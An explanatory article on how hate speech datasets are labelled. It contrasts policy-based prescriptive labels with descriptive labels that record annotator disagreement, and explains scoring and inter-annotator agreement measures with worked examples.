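# Prescriptive and descriptive labels in content moderation datasets

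## How posts get their labels, and what the two approaches are

A hate speech classifier is a program that predicts whether a social media post is hateful. Platforms use classifiers to remove posts or pass them to a human moderator, and researchers use them to estimate how much hatred circulates online. A classifier learns from a dataset of example posts rather than from hand-written rules. People called annotators give each post a label such as "hateful" or "not hateful", and the classifier's makers then test it against more labels of the same sort. The question the annotators were asked therefore affects both what the classifier learns and which of its predictions count as mistakes.

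Dataset builders can put that question in two quite different ways. In prescriptive labelling, annotators receive written criteria and decide whether the post meets them, whatever they personally think of it. In descriptive labelling, annotators give their own view, and the builders keep the differences between their answers as information. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, gave the two approaches these names. (NLP is natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language.)

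### From a post to a gold label

Bhandari (2023), in *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection*, divides building a dataset into seven decisions: how to define "hate", where to get the posts, which labels annotators can choose between, what to put in their instructions, how to run the labelling, who the annotators are, and how to combine their answers. Builders needn't make these decisions in order, and some settle on a definition only while writing the instructions.

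*Web(er) of Hate* (Wang, Caines and Hutchings, 2025) surveys 135 datasets in 36 languages. Of these, 70 used posts from Twitter, now X. The most common way to pick posts, used for 73 datasets, was to search for particular words or hashtags. One practical reason to search is that a random sample of posts contains very little hate. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) drew 1,000 random posts from Bluesky and judged only 2.7% of them unsafe, a figure that includes pornography, gore and threats as well as hate.

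Annotators then read the posts and choose labels. In 34 of the datasets in the survey they choose between yes and no, and in 54 they choose from a hierarchy of finer categories, though 43 of those hierarchies begin with a yes-or-no question. The annotators may be a few trained people or a large crowd of workers paid through an online marketplace such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. Wang and colleagues found that most datasets have several people label each post. In 47 of them every annotator labelled every post, while in 29 each post went to a handful of annotators from a larger pool, most often two.

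Annotators sometimes disagree about a post, but most dataset builders want one label for it. This is the gold label, which training and testing both treat as correct. Builders can produce it by aggregation, which uses a formula to reduce the separate answers to one. The formula is usually a simple majority, as it was for 48 of the surveyed datasets. Builders can also use adjudication, in which the annotators discuss the case or an expert decides. Builders held meetings to settle disagreements for eight datasets and brought in annotators from outside the original group for 27. For nine datasets, they discarded the disputed posts. Builders can also skip this step and publish annotator-level labels, which are each person's separate answers.

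Once the posts are labeled, the builders split the dataset. They train the model on one part, using an algorithm that adjusts the model's weights (its internal numbers) until the predictions fit the labels as well as possible. They hold back the other part, run the trained model on it and compare its predictions with the gold labels. In *Policy-as-Prompt*, Palla, Redondo García and colleagues (2025) describe how platforms run this pipeline continuously, with new data and repeated rounds of training. They note that this gets complicated when platforms revise their rules, because relabeling old posts is often impractical.

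### The policy and the annotation guidelines

A platform's policy is its written rules on what it does not allow. The annotation guidelines are the instructions that annotators work from, and they may turn the policy into detailed criteria, exceptions and examples. Palla and colleagues describe a hierarchy with platform-wide principles at the top, rules for particular products below them, and detailed annotation guidelines lower still. They call the process of turning abstract aims into usable instructions "operationalisation", which includes training annotators as well as writing their instructions.

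Policies vary a lot in how much they leave to this step. Majumdar and colleagues count about 3,000 words in Bluesky's policy, about 10,600 in TikTok's and about 26,300 in Meta's. Bluesky defines its "intolerant" label in a single line about discrimination against protected groups, which gives an annotator little help with a sarcastic post about immigration.

The same researchers had to fill such gaps when they labelled Bluesky posts themselves. Two of them independently labelled 100 trial posts using the platform's official definitions. They reviewed every disagreement and wrote rules in a shared codebook for difficult cases, such as artistic nudity, figurative talk of violence and political criticism. Then they labelled the 1,000 random posts and disagreed on 31. They settled 21 of these through discussion, which also led them to revise the guidelines further, and a third annotator decided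 the remaining 10. The final guidelines contained many decisions that Bluesky had not written down. Another team working just as carefully from the same policy could write guidelines that give some posts different labels.

The builders of academic datasets often choose a definition of hate speech themselves instead of basing their guidelines on a platform's policy. Of the 135 datasets in the survey by Wang and colleagues, 71 borrowed a definition from earlier work, 41 had their own, and 23 reported none.

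### Prescriptive and descriptive labels

Röttger and colleagues observe that some labelling tasks are subjective, meaning that people hold diverse and valid beliefs about the right label. Hate speech is their main example. Dataset builders can respond in two ways. The descriptive approach encourages annotators' subjectivity, so that the dataset works like a very fine-grained survey of individual beliefs. The prescriptive approach discourages subjectivity by asking annotators to apply one specific belief, which the builders set out in the guidelines. A model trained on the resulting labels should then apply that belief consistently to new posts.

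The questions the researchers wrote for a small annotation experiment show the difference between the two approaches. The descriptive question was "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The prescriptive question was "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?", with a link to detailed criteria. The researchers told people answering the descriptive question to disregard any impression of what others might find hateful, and people answering the prescriptive question to disregard their own feelings about the post.

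A prescriptive label records whether a post meets criteria fixed in the guidelines, and a descriptive label records an annotator's own view. The same annotator can sincerely give a post two labels that differ, because people can apply a rule they disagree with.

Röttger and colleagues chose the words "descriptive" and "prescriptive" for their older uses. In linguistics, descriptive work studies how people use language, while prescriptive grammar sets rules for how they should use it. For example, a descriptive linguist notes that many English speakers say "less people", while a prescriptive grammarian tells them to say "fewer". Ethics similarly separates the study of the moral judgments people make from the question of how they ought to act. In datasets, the prescription is about how annotators should label a post, and it applies equally when the correct label is "not hateful".

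Researchers use "prescriptive" and "descriptive" in different ways. Balagopalan and colleagues (2023) call a label descriptive when it is a verdict computed from answers about whether listed features are present in the item. Here, "descriptive" has the different meaning that Röttger and colleagues gave it.

They say the choice depends on what the dataset is for, and they call neither approach superior. A researcher who wants to model different beliefs about hate speech needs descriptive labels, while an engineer at a social media company who needs a model to apply the company's content policy needs prescriptive ones. They ask dataset builders to choose one approach deliberately and state which they chose.

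Datasets fall along a range between the two approaches, and the same paper sorts 11 English-language ones from most descriptive to most prescriptive. At the descriptive end, Sap and colleagues had 641 people label a set of 15 posts for toxicity. At the prescriptive end are two datasets by Vidgen and colleagues, for which annotators had very detailed guidelines and experts helped to resolve disagreements. A widely used hate speech dataset by Davidson and colleagues sits in the middle, not clearly aligned with either approach. Its annotators worked from a short definition, but they had to form their own opinions on parts of it, such as the writer's perceived intent.

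### One post under three rules

Suppose somebody posts this:

> My neighbour told me today that people from over the border are "all lazy". What an ignorant thing to say. I've worked with them for years and he's wrong.

Ten people read the post and answer the descriptive question, which is whether they personally find it hateful. Six do, perhaps because the insult hurts even when quoted, or because they would rather nobody repeated it. Four don't, because the writer clearly rejects the insult.

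Suppose the platform's policy forbids insulting generalisations about people's national origin but exempts posts that quote such a remark in order to condemn it. Such exemptions are fairly common. Meta's *Hateful Conduct* policy, for example, allows people to share someone else's speech to condemn it if their intention is clear, but says Meta may remove the post if it is unclear. *HateCheck* (2020), a collection of posts for testing classifiers, is divided into 29 tests, each with a single gold label. One test consists of 173 posts that quote a hateful statement while denouncing it, as listed in *Checking HateCheck* (2022). Their gold label is "non-hateful".

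The neighbour post can therefore end up in a dataset with any of three labels.

| Method | Working | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote on personal views | 6 of 10 answered "hateful", which is more than half | Hateful |
| Soft label | 6 ÷ 10 | 0.6 |
| Policy | An insulting generalisation, but in a quotation that the writer condemns, so the exemption applies | Not hateful |

A soft label is the share of annotators who chose a given answer. Bhandari gives a commercial example, Google's Perspective API, which scores comments for toxicity. If three in ten annotators consider a comment toxic, its training target is 0.3. The soft label and the majority label in the table come from the same ten answers. The soft label is 0.6 and the majority label is "hateful", which it would also be if the soft label were 0.9.

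The policy label doesn't depend on how many of the ten found the post hateful, and the exemption would apply even if all of them had. But people produce the policy label too, and some of them will overlook the exemption. Builders may also take a vote among these people, in this case to catch mistakes in applying a rule that already determines the label. Röttger and colleagues treat such disagreement as a sign that either someone misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines need more work.

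If a classifier does not flag the neighbour post, it is counted as correct under the policy label but as missing a hateful post under the majority label.

### How to score a classifier

Most classifier scores start from a count of hits and misses against the gold labels. For example, a test set might have 100 posts, 10 of them with the gold label "hateful". The classifier might flag 12 posts, including 6 of the 10 labeled hateful.

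Precision is the share of flagged posts that are hateful, here 6 ÷ 12 = 0.50. Recall is the share of hateful posts that the classifier flagged, here 6 ÷ 10 = 0.60. A classifier can usually raise one by letting the other fall. For example, if it flags every post, recall is perfect but precision is very low.

F1 combines the two into one number, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.50 × 0.60 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.55

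F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. It stays close to the lower of the two, so a classifier cannot get a good F1 by doing well on only one of them. On the random posts that Majumdar and colleagues labelled, Bluesky's own moderation system flagged only unsafe posts, for a precision of 1.00, but missed about 88% of the unsafe posts, for a recall of 0.12. Its F1 was 0.22, while a plain average of precision and recall would have been 0.56.

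Accuracy, the share of all posts that the classifier labels correctly, is a simpler measure but can be very misleading. The classifier in the example is right about 6 hateful posts and 84 harmless ones, so its accuracy is 90%. A program that never flags anything would also score 90%. Google's course material gives a similar example, in which a class appears 1% of the time and a model that always predicts "negative" is useless despite being 99% accurate.

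Most classifiers score each post between 0 and 1 and flag posts above a threshold that somebody has to choose, so all these figures depend on that threshold. ROC AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures the quality of the scores without fixing a threshold. The curve plots recall against the share of harmless posts wrongly flagged as the threshold changes. Google explains ROC AUC more simply as the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen positive example (here, a hateful post) higher than a randomly chosen negative one.

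Suppose two hateful posts score 0.9 and 0.4, and three harmless posts score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. That makes six pairs of one hateful and one harmless post. The hateful post scores higher in every pair except 0.4 and 0.7, so five of the six are in the right order and the ROC AUC is 5 ÷ 6 ≈ 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ordering gives 1.0.

### How to measure agreement between annotators

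Agreement measures compare annotators' labels with one another, not with a gold label. If all ten annotators miss the exemption that applies to the neighbour post, they agree perfectly even though all their labels are wrong under the policy.

James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, defines percentage agreement as the share of items to which annotators give the same label. With more than two annotators, a common method is to count the pairs of annotators who agree. Suppose the ten people label four posts. All ten call post A hateful and posts B and C not hateful, and they split six to four on the neighbour post. Ten people form 45 pairs. On the neighbour post, the six who said "hateful" form 15 agreeing pairs and the four who said "not hateful" form 6, so 21 of the 45 pairs agree, or 0.47. On the other three posts, every pair agrees. The average over the four posts is (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.47)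 ÷ 4 ≈ 0.87, so the percentage agreement is 87%.

Some of that agreement would turn up even if people labelled without looking at the posts. Fleiss' kappa (κ) corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, 0 means chance-level agreement, and a negative value means less agreement than chance. For two categories, the formula in *Bayesian Joint Modeling of Interrater and Intrarater Reliability with Multilevel Data* (2024) calculates chance agreement by pooling all the labels. In the example, 16 of the 40 labels are "hateful", a share of 0.4, so two labels drawn at random would match with probability 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52. The observed agreement is 0.87, so κ = (0.87 − 0.52) ÷ (1 − 0.52) ≈ 0.72.

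As *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) points out, the chance figure is an assumption about how people would label if the posts made no difference, and nobody observes it directly. It also depends on the mix of posts. If we replace post A with another post that all ten annotators call harmless, percentage agreement is still 87%. But now only 6 of the 40 labels are "hateful", a share of 0.15, so chance agreement rises to 0.15² + 0.85² ≈ 0.75. Kappa drops to about 0.48, although the annotators agree just as much on each post as before. Kappas from datasets with very different shares of hateful posts are therefore hard to compare, and it helps to see the percentage agreement next to them. Researchers often describe particular ranges of kappa as "moderate" or "substantial", but James notes that the cut-offs are not universally accepted.

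## The case for labels fixed by a policy

A platform's policy applies to all its users. If the policy exempts quotations that the writer condemns, the neighbour post should stay up no matter who wrote or reviews it. To apply that exemption, a classifier needs training posts labelled according to it. Annotators' personal views will sometimes lead to the same labels, but a classifier trained on the majority labels of the ten imaginary annotators would flag posts that the policy allows.

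Röttger and colleagues' first argument for prescriptive labelling is that it produces labels that follow a chosen policy. Such policies can be long. The guidelines for Facebook's moderators, which a whistleblower shared in 2021, filled 300 pages. Annotators who simply report their feelings will not reproduce rules that extensive.

Using somebody else's labels is risky too. In *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022) describe how the AI company OpenAI built a classifier for harmful text. Models they trained on public datasets did badly on the text OpenAI received. They blame both mismatched categories and differences in the texts, as OpenAI's were usually much longer. They don't separate the two causes, so the finding only partly supports the argument. *The Unappreciated Role of Intent in Algorithmic Moderation of Social Media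 Content* (2024) lists questions to ask about any abuse dataset, including whether the annotators' instructions match the platform's own policy.

A fixed rule also makes disagreement between annotators useful. Röttger and colleagues see disagreement under the same criteria as "a call to action", because dataset builders can correct a mistaken label or rewrite an unclear guideline. Agreement between annotators then becomes a rough measure of the dataset's quality. It can't serve that purpose for descriptive labels, because builders invite annotators to differ and there may be nothing to fix when they do.

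### Three datasets with fixed criteria

Three academic datasets show how this works in practice. For *Learning from the Worst*, Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020) asked annotators to write posts that would fool a hate speech classifier, label them and check one another's labels. They retrained the classifier after each of four rounds. *Introducing CAD* (Vidgen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) presents the Contextual Abuse Dataset (CAD), for which annotators read whole conversations on Reddit. For *SemEval-2023 Task 10*, Kirk, Yin and colleagues (2023) built a dataset for a competition to detect sexism, and they say explicitly that they follow the prescriptive approach. Half of their comments come from Reddit and half from Gab, a social network popular with the far right.

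Researchers still use these datasets. *Explaining Matters* (2025) tests sexism classifiers on the competition data, and *Graphically Speaking* (2025) uses CAD to test classifiers that take the conversation into account.

| Dataset | Size | Annotators | Labels per post | Who settled disagreements | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Learning from the Worst* | 41,255 posts | 20 | The writer's own, plus checks by one to five others | An expert | Alpha of 0.82, 0.55 and 0.52 in rounds 2, 3 and 4 |
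| *Introducing CAD* | 26,550 entries | 12 | Two | The annotators in discussion with an expert | Kappa of 0.58 |
| *SemEval-2023 Task 10* | 20,000 comments | 19 | Three | A team of four experts | 96% of majority labels correct in a 200-comment trial |

Krippendorff's alpha, like kappa, measures agreement corrected for chance, and is interpreted in much the same way. The figures in the last column still can't be ranked against each other, because the alphas come from annotators who judged whether a label was correct, the kappa from people who labelled independently, and the 96% from a comparison with gold labels.

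### Drafting the criteria

Kirk and colleagues developed their criteria first, by reviewing seven earlier schemes for classifying sexism, drafting their own and adjusting it after trying it on real comments. They define sexist content as abuse directed towards women because of their gender, alone or in combination with another identity, and divide it into four categories and 11 narrower types. Their guidelines add clarifying notes, examples and edge cases.

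Criteria should also cover what annotators should allow. Markov and colleagues' scheme has a separate subcategory, treated as acceptable, for hateful speech that someone quotes to comment on it. An annotator labelling the neighbour post would not have to work out this exemption alone.

Boundaries between labels also need careful definition. In *On Analyzing Annotation Consistency in Online Abusive Behavior Datasets*, Awal, Cao and colleagues (2020) examined three popular datasets and found substantial inconsistency, particularly between labels with similar meanings, such as "abusive" and "hate". Markov and colleagues try to keep their categories from overlapping, and say that dividing them into subcategories can greatly reduce disagreement.

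Whoever writes the criteria decides what counts as hate, and it is fair to ask who gave them that authority. For *Learning from the Worst*, Vidgen and colleagues gave annotators a list of 29 identities to focus on, including women, Muslims and gay people. They excluded men, white people and heterosexuals, so abuse of those groups does not count as hate in their dataset. Readers will disagree about whether this exclusion is defensible.

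Defenders of prescriptive labels reply that people who disagree with the rule can at least find it and argue with it. Röttger and colleagues see this as a form of accountability. A classifier trained on majority votes on annotators' personal views still enforces somebody's idea of hate, but an outsider would have to reconstruct that unwritten idea from thousands of labels.

A visible choice can still be unfair, though, and Röttger and colleagues warn that it can shut out minority beliefs if marginalised people have no part in it. *The Uli Dataset* (2023), a collection of posts labelled for gendered abuse, shows one way to include them. Its makers held focus groups before settling their early criteria. Four researchers who identify as marginalised genders then labelled small batches of posts, which led to changes in the guidelines. These expert annotators held that any hate speech aimed at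 a person of marginalised gender is gendered abuse, even if its words have nothing to do with gender. Under the final guidelines, annotators therefore judge each post twice, once assuming that its target is such a person and once assuming that it isn't.

Wider consultation still produces one set of criteria. Kirk and colleagues admit that any classifier built from their data will "inherit our values", which they describe as mainly Western and English-speaking. They also admit that people may legitimately draw the line elsewhere.

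The accountability argument is also much stronger for academic datasets than for platforms. The makers of all three datasets in the table published their guidelines, while Facebook's reached the public through a whistleblower. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) falls in between. It gives a short definition of each category that the company's moderation model detects and explains, for example, that hateful content about chess players counts as "harassment" and not "hate", because chess players are not a protected group. A developer can dispute that distinction, but would need the detailed instructions to dispute a borderline decision, because a definition of one or two sentences has too little detail.

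### Training the annotators

Written criteria do little good if annotators don't learn them. Kirk and colleagues tested this on 200 comments with gold labels. They first had crowd workers label the comments, collecting seven labels per comment from a pool of 176 workers, and took the majority label for each. The majority label was correct for 96% of the sexist comments but only 4% of the others. Since 57 of the 200 comments were sexist, the crowd was right on roughly 30% of the whole set, while labeling every comment "not sexist" would have scored 72%.

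The researchers then recruited and trained 19 women, whose majority labels were right 96% of the time. The women also put 84% of the sexist comments in the right one of four broad categories of sexism, compared with 28% for the crowd.

Training probably doesn't explain the whole gap. To get the job, the 19 had to pass a screening test of 200 comments, apparently the same 200 used in the comparison. They had therefore been selected for doing well, while the people they were compared with had not been selected at all. The result is still good evidence that builders can find and prepare people who apply detailed criteria accurately, and that an unprepared crowd may do very badly.

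The other teams also trained their annotators at length. CAD's annotators had four weeks of training, including one-to-one sessions. Annotators for *Learning from the Worst* had an onboarding session, half a day of training and a test assignment, then a short meeting every day they worked.

Crowd workers can label posts according to a policy if the dataset's builders teach them one rule at a time. For *Explainable Abuse Detection as Intent Classification and Slot Filling* (2022), workers had to pass a quiz on a rule before they could label posts under it. Each batch of 30 posts covered one rule and included two ordinary posts with known answers, and workers took another quiz after every batch. In a pilot, nobody passed the quiz without understanding the task.

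Even well-trained annotators bring their own views to labeling. Röttger and colleagues concede that guidelines can discourage subjectivity but cannot eliminate it. They cite work by Sap and colleagues in which targeted instructions reduced racial bias in hate speech labels without removing it.

Vidgen and colleagues report a related problem in *Learning from the Worst*. Their classifier did well when the same annotators had contributed to both the training and test data, but its performance dropped substantially on posts from annotators held out of training. They attributed this to annotator bias. Because these annotators also wrote the posts, some of the drop may reflect their writing habits rather than their idea of hate. The team then took about half of each test set from annotators absent from the training data, so that a classifier could not score well just by picking up individual habits.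 They also published an ID for each post's annotator so that others can look for bias.

Supporters of prescriptive labelling disagree about whom to hire. Bhandari thinks a precise codebook leaves so little room for subjectivity that dataset builders can use annotators of any background. Röttger and colleagues recommend a diverse team even when the guidelines are strict. Kirk and colleagues hired only women, both to limit implicit bias and to involve the people whom sexism harms most. Bhandari's advice follows most directly from the prescriptive idea, but it is safe only if the codebook leaves little to personal judgement.

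### Labelling and adjudication

After training, at least two people usually label or check each post, so that mistakes show up as disagreements. CAD's annotators had long training and a detailed codebook but still disagreed often, with a moderate kappa of 0.58. Kappa was 0.75 for slurs used without hateful intent but 0.27 for "counter speech", which challenges someone else's abuse. Vidgen and colleagues point out that counter speech made up less than 1% of the labels, so annotators had little practice with it, and that it can be hard to tell whether a reply opposes abuse or quietly supports it. *Confronting Abusive Language Online* (2020), a survey of the field, mentions another dataset on which annotators agreed poorly about aggressiveness and offensiveness despite detailed guidelines. Guidelines can raise agreement a lot, as they did in the experiment by Röttger and colleagues, but they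 don't guarantee high agreement.

In the prescriptive approach, however, these first labels are only a draft. CAD's kappa measures how much two annotators agreed before they discussed the post. They then discussed every disagreement with an expert, using the codebook, until they settled on a label. One Reddit entry opens by calling the politician Bernie Sanders imperfect and "therefore" a "garbage human being". On its own this looks like abuse, but the rest of the entry shows that the writer is being ironic.

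Vidgen and colleagues chose discussion over a vote because a majority of annotators can be wrong about a difficult case. Kirk and colleagues also avoided a majority vote on whether a comment was sexist, sending it to an expert if any of the three annotators disagreed. For the finer categories, they accepted two votes out of three. In *Learning from the Worst*, experts reviewed between 760 and 1,011 posts in each round, or about 9% of the total. They threw out 385 posts from the first round as entirely incorrect.

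Adjudication misses some labelling errors. Two of the researchers behind the sexism dataset inspected 100 test comments on which the competition's ten best classifiers all disagreed with the gold label. They decided that the gold label was right for 76 and wrong for 24. The error rate in the whole dataset is probably much lower, since these comments were unusually hard. One mislabelled comment was "This woman is just stupid", which annotators had marked as sexist although the guidelines don't count a non-gendered insult to one woman. The researchers could call that label an error only because they had a rule to check it against.

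### Revising the guidelines

Some disagreements come from the guidelines rather than the annotators. Palla and colleagues describe annotators testing draft policies with invented scenarios and edge cases. At OpenAI, Markov and colleagues held regular calibration sessions to review ambiguous cases, including those where outside annotators and the company's auditors disagreed, and then added examples and clearer definitions to the instructions. They warn that vague instructions force annotators to rely on their own judgement, which produces inconsistent labels that make the model harder to train.

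Revising the rules during annotation can make early labels inconsistent with later ones. For CAD, an expert therefore reviewed every entry in a single pass after the discussions had finished and the codebook was final.

Röttger and colleagues accept that guidelines will never cover every post, however much they are revised, and note that even extensive legal definitions of hate speech leave room for interpretation. Kirk and colleagues judged 24 labels wrong, but considered nine of them possible grey areas, where a little more context or a slightly different reading of the guidelines could change the correct label. They often could not tell whether a writer was criticising one woman for something she did or using her to make a point about women in general.

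A defender of prescriptive labels can reply that courts and referees also work with incomplete rules. When a hard case comes up, someone decides it and records the decision, so the next annotator doesn't have to guess. Some apparent gaps in the rules also come from missing context. Annotators for the sexism dataset saw each comment in isolation, while CAD's annotators saw the thread and needed the earlier posts for roughly a quarter to a third of their labels for abuse.

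It is harder to show that revision makes annotators more consistent. Vidgen and colleagues updated the guidelines for *Learning from the Worst* after each round, but alpha fell from 0.82 in the second round to 0.55 in the third and 0.52 in the fourth. The posts also changed. Implicit abuse, which annotators tend to disagree about more, rose from 15% of the hateful posts in the second round to 24% in the third. These figures therefore don't show whether the revisions helped. A fair test would have two similar groups of annotators label the same posts, one using the old guidelines and the other using the new ones.

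More detailed guidelines take longer to learn, and annotators need time to look things up as they work. Examples can also mislead. Bhandari cites research by Parmar and colleagues in which crowd workers picked up recurring patterns from the examples in their instructions and reproduced them in the data. Models trained on that data did badly on cases that didn't fit the patterns.

### Checking labels at a company

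Markov and colleagues explain how OpenAI checks labels during annotation. Auditors first tried labelling a random sample and measuring how often the annotators agreed with them, but harmful text is too rare for this to work well. Only 0.017% of sampled user prompts contained hateful threats, so an annotator who never used that label would almost always agree with the auditor.

The team now picks 20 texts for each category. Ten are texts that annotators labelled harmful, which can reveal false alarms. The other ten are texts that the current model gives more than a 50% chance of being harmful, which can reveal cases that annotators missed. The auditors label all 20, and the team calculates the annotators' F1, treating the auditors' labels as correct. A low score in one category shows which rules the annotators need to review.

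The team also uses models to look for mistakes in the training data. They split the data in half, train one model on each half and have each model label the half it has not seen. They flag every text where the model's label differs from the existing one, and auditors check a random sample of these. If more than 30% of the checked labels are wrong, annotators relabel all the flagged texts.

This kind of search makes sense only if there is a correct label to recover. A descriptive label that a model fails to predict might just be a sincere but unusual opinion. The search also misses errors when most annotators misread a rule in the same way, because both models will learn the misreading and flag nothing. Human auditors still have to find those errors.

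OpenAI has kept the general approach. Its 2026 document describes a repeated cycle for its current moderation model, using real text stripped of identifying details, expert labels and some artificial examples. The company chooses texts for labelling through active learning, which favours those likely to improve the model most, such as ones it classifies with low confidence. The document cites the 2022 paper for details of the annotation.

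### When the policy changes

Suppose the platform drops its exemption for quotations that the writer condemns. The neighbour post now breaks the rules, although its text hasn't changed. Every similar post in the training data is still labelled under the old rule, so a classifier trained on those posts will learn that rule. The test labels are out of date too, so a classifier that applies the new rule correctly will be scored as wrong on such posts.

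The time relabelling takes is probably the most serious practical objection to prescriptive labels. Palla and colleagues call relabelling impractical, and the hours spent annotating CAD support this. Its 12 annotators each worked 10 to 20 hours a week for 12 weeks, a total of 1,440 to 2,880 hours for 26,550 entries, or roughly three to six and a half minutes per entry. At that rate, a platform would need at least 54,000 hours to relabel a million posts.

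Policies do change. The classifier that Markov and colleagues described in 2022 predicted eight categories. The model in OpenAI's 2026 document has 13, including new ones for advice on committing illicit acts and for instructions on self-harm. A text that annotators cleared under all eight original categories might belong in one of the new ones, and its old labels don't show whether it does.

Builders can make a dataset easier to update when a policy changes by recording why each post got its label. Kirk and colleagues did this with their 11 types of sexism. If a platform using their data decided to allow the casual use of gendered slurs, it could find the 910 comments of that type and relabel them without rereading the other 19,090. It should still check the 910 first, since each comment has only one type and a few may break another rule.

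Making a rule broader is harder, because a newly forbidden kind of remark could be in any of the dataset's 15,146 comments labelled "not sexist". Extra labels can still help. Annotators also marked comments that abused some group other than women, and a majority did so for 2,098 of the 15,146. A platform that wanted to extend its rule to racism or antisemitism could start with those.

Descriptive labels don't go out of date in the same way, because they remain a true record of what people thought at the time. But they don't show what either the old policy or the new one requires. Palla and colleagues describe how to avoid retraining by giving a language model the new policy text along with each post. The platform would still need some posts labelled under the new policy to check that the model was applying it correctly.

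## The case for labels that record disagreement

Six of the ten imaginary annotators found the neighbour post hateful and four didn't. A platform that has already exempted such posts can ignore the split, but it is useful to whoever decides on the exemption because it suggests how the people subject to it might react. Researchers who favour descriptive labels want dataset builders to keep a record of such disagreement. They argue that it reveals something about posts and their readers, and that a majority vote erases the views of smaller groups. They also think that the people most affected by hate speech and its removal should have a say in what counts as hateful.

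### Disagreement as information

Aroyo and Welty (2015) made an influential version of the argument in *Truth Is a Lie*, using medical texts. They had crowd workers read sentences and choose how two terms in each were related. The workers all agreed about a sentence calling antibiotics the first treatment for typhus. They disagreed about a sentence saying that when antibiotics were scarce, DDT was used against the insects that carry typhus. That sentence only hints that antibiotics treat the disease, and the disagreement was a sign that it was vague.

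Aroyo and Welty record disagreement by counting how many workers chose each answer and treating the counts as a vector. An answer's score is its count divided by the vector's length. If six workers labelled a post "hateful" and four labelled it "not hateful", "hateful" would score 6 ÷ √(6² + 4²) ≈ 0.83, compared with 1 for a unanimous post and 0.71 for an even split. Aroyo and Welty use these scores in place of yes-or-no labels and call the approach "crowd truth".

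Aroyo and Welty also object to detailed guidelines, which in their experience reduce disagreement without improving the labels. They call this "perfuming the agreement scores". One set of guidelines told annotators to assume that geographic relations are static, so they had to label Monica Lewinsky as located in Washington in a sentence about her going elsewhere to get away from the city.

The objection is weaker when the guidelines express a platform's policy. The Lewinsky label is wrong because the guidelines were supposed to capture what the sentence means. A content policy is supposed to settle what the platform allows, so it may reasonably force a choice that some annotators dislike. People can also disagree about hate speech when the text is clear. They can understand the neighbour post perfectly and still differ on whether repeating the insult is hateful.

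Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, prefers the term "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" implies that the views can't all be right. Labels can vary because the text is ambiguous, an annotator is unsure, opinions differ or several answers are correct. She distinguishes this variation from errors, such as lapses of attention. A single label works well for "Does this image contain a bird?" but often not for "Is this comment toxic?" She asks dataset builders to publish each annotator's labels, even if only for a small part of the data.

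In *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, Basile, Cabitza and colleagues (2021) distinguish weak and strong forms of their position, perspectivism. Weak perspectivists collect many views of each item but may still reduce them to one label, while strong perspectivists keep all the labels through training and testing. The weak form is broad enough to include a meeting at which experts discuss an item and settle on one answer, provided everyone can give their view, so the discussions that settled disagreements in CAD might count. The dispute with prescriptive labelling is mostly about the strong form.

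Basile and colleagues worry that a classifier trained on majority labels presents the majority's opinion as objective advice. Suppose one annotator in ten belongs to a group that a certain phrase insults. Everyone in the group finds the phrase hateful and nobody else does. The majority label will be "not hateful" every time, and a classifier that never flags the phrase will get a perfect score on it. A soft label of 0.1 would record that some annotators objected, but it would look the same if a random tenth of the annotators had objected. Only annotator-level labels, with some information about the annotators, can show that the same group objects each time.

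Recording disagreement now has wide support among people who study annotation. Kapania, Posada and colleagues (2026) reviewed research published at seven major venues between 2020 and 2025, and they call the habit of treating disagreement as technical noise a "consensus trap".

### Who finds what toxic

If disagreement came only from carelessness, it shouldn't depend much on who the annotators are. Kumar, Kelley and colleagues tested this in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021) by recruiting 17,280 people in the United States to rate 107,620 comments from Twitter, Reddit and the message board 4chan. Five people rated each comment on a five-point scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic".

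The five raters disagreed at least slightly on 85% of the comments. That figure is high partly because it includes cases where one person chose "slightly toxic" and four chose "not at all toxic", and partly because the researchers deliberately picked many contested comments. Half the dataset had Perspective API scores between 0.5 and 0.8, a range that included the comments people had disagreed about most in a pilot. Sharp splits were much rarer, with only 7.5% of comments having a variance of 3 or more. The maximum variance, 4.8, occurs when two people choose one end of the scale and three choose the other.

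The patterns in the disagreement are better evidence for the descriptive position. The researchers estimated how each trait changed a person's odds of rating a random comment at least "moderately toxic", holding the other traits constant.

| Annotator | Compared with | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Religion very important to them | Religion not important | 1.84 |
| LGBTQ+ | Not LGBTQ+ | 1.64 |
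| Has been a target of toxic content | Has not | 1.48 |
| Parent | Not a parent | 1.33 |
| Aged 18 to 24 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.24 |
| Racial or ethnic minority | Not a minority | 1.13 |
| Conservative | Liberal | 1.02 (not significant) |
| Woman | Man | 0.95 (not significant) |
| Has witnessed toxic content | Has not | 0.78 |

People's experiences, as well as their identities, affect how they label comments. Those who had been attacked themselves rated more comments as toxic, while those who had only seen others attacked rated fewer as toxic, perhaps because they had become used to it.

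Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) also looked at beliefs in *Annotators with Attitudes*. They had 641 people rate the same 15 posts: five anti-Black posts, five harmless posts in African American English, and five that contained swearing but no insult to any group. The raters also answered questions about their attitudes. The higher they scored on a scale of racist beliefs, the less racist they found the anti-Black posts, with a correlation of −0.57. Squaring the correlation shows that the scale accounts for roughly a third of the variation in people's average ratings.

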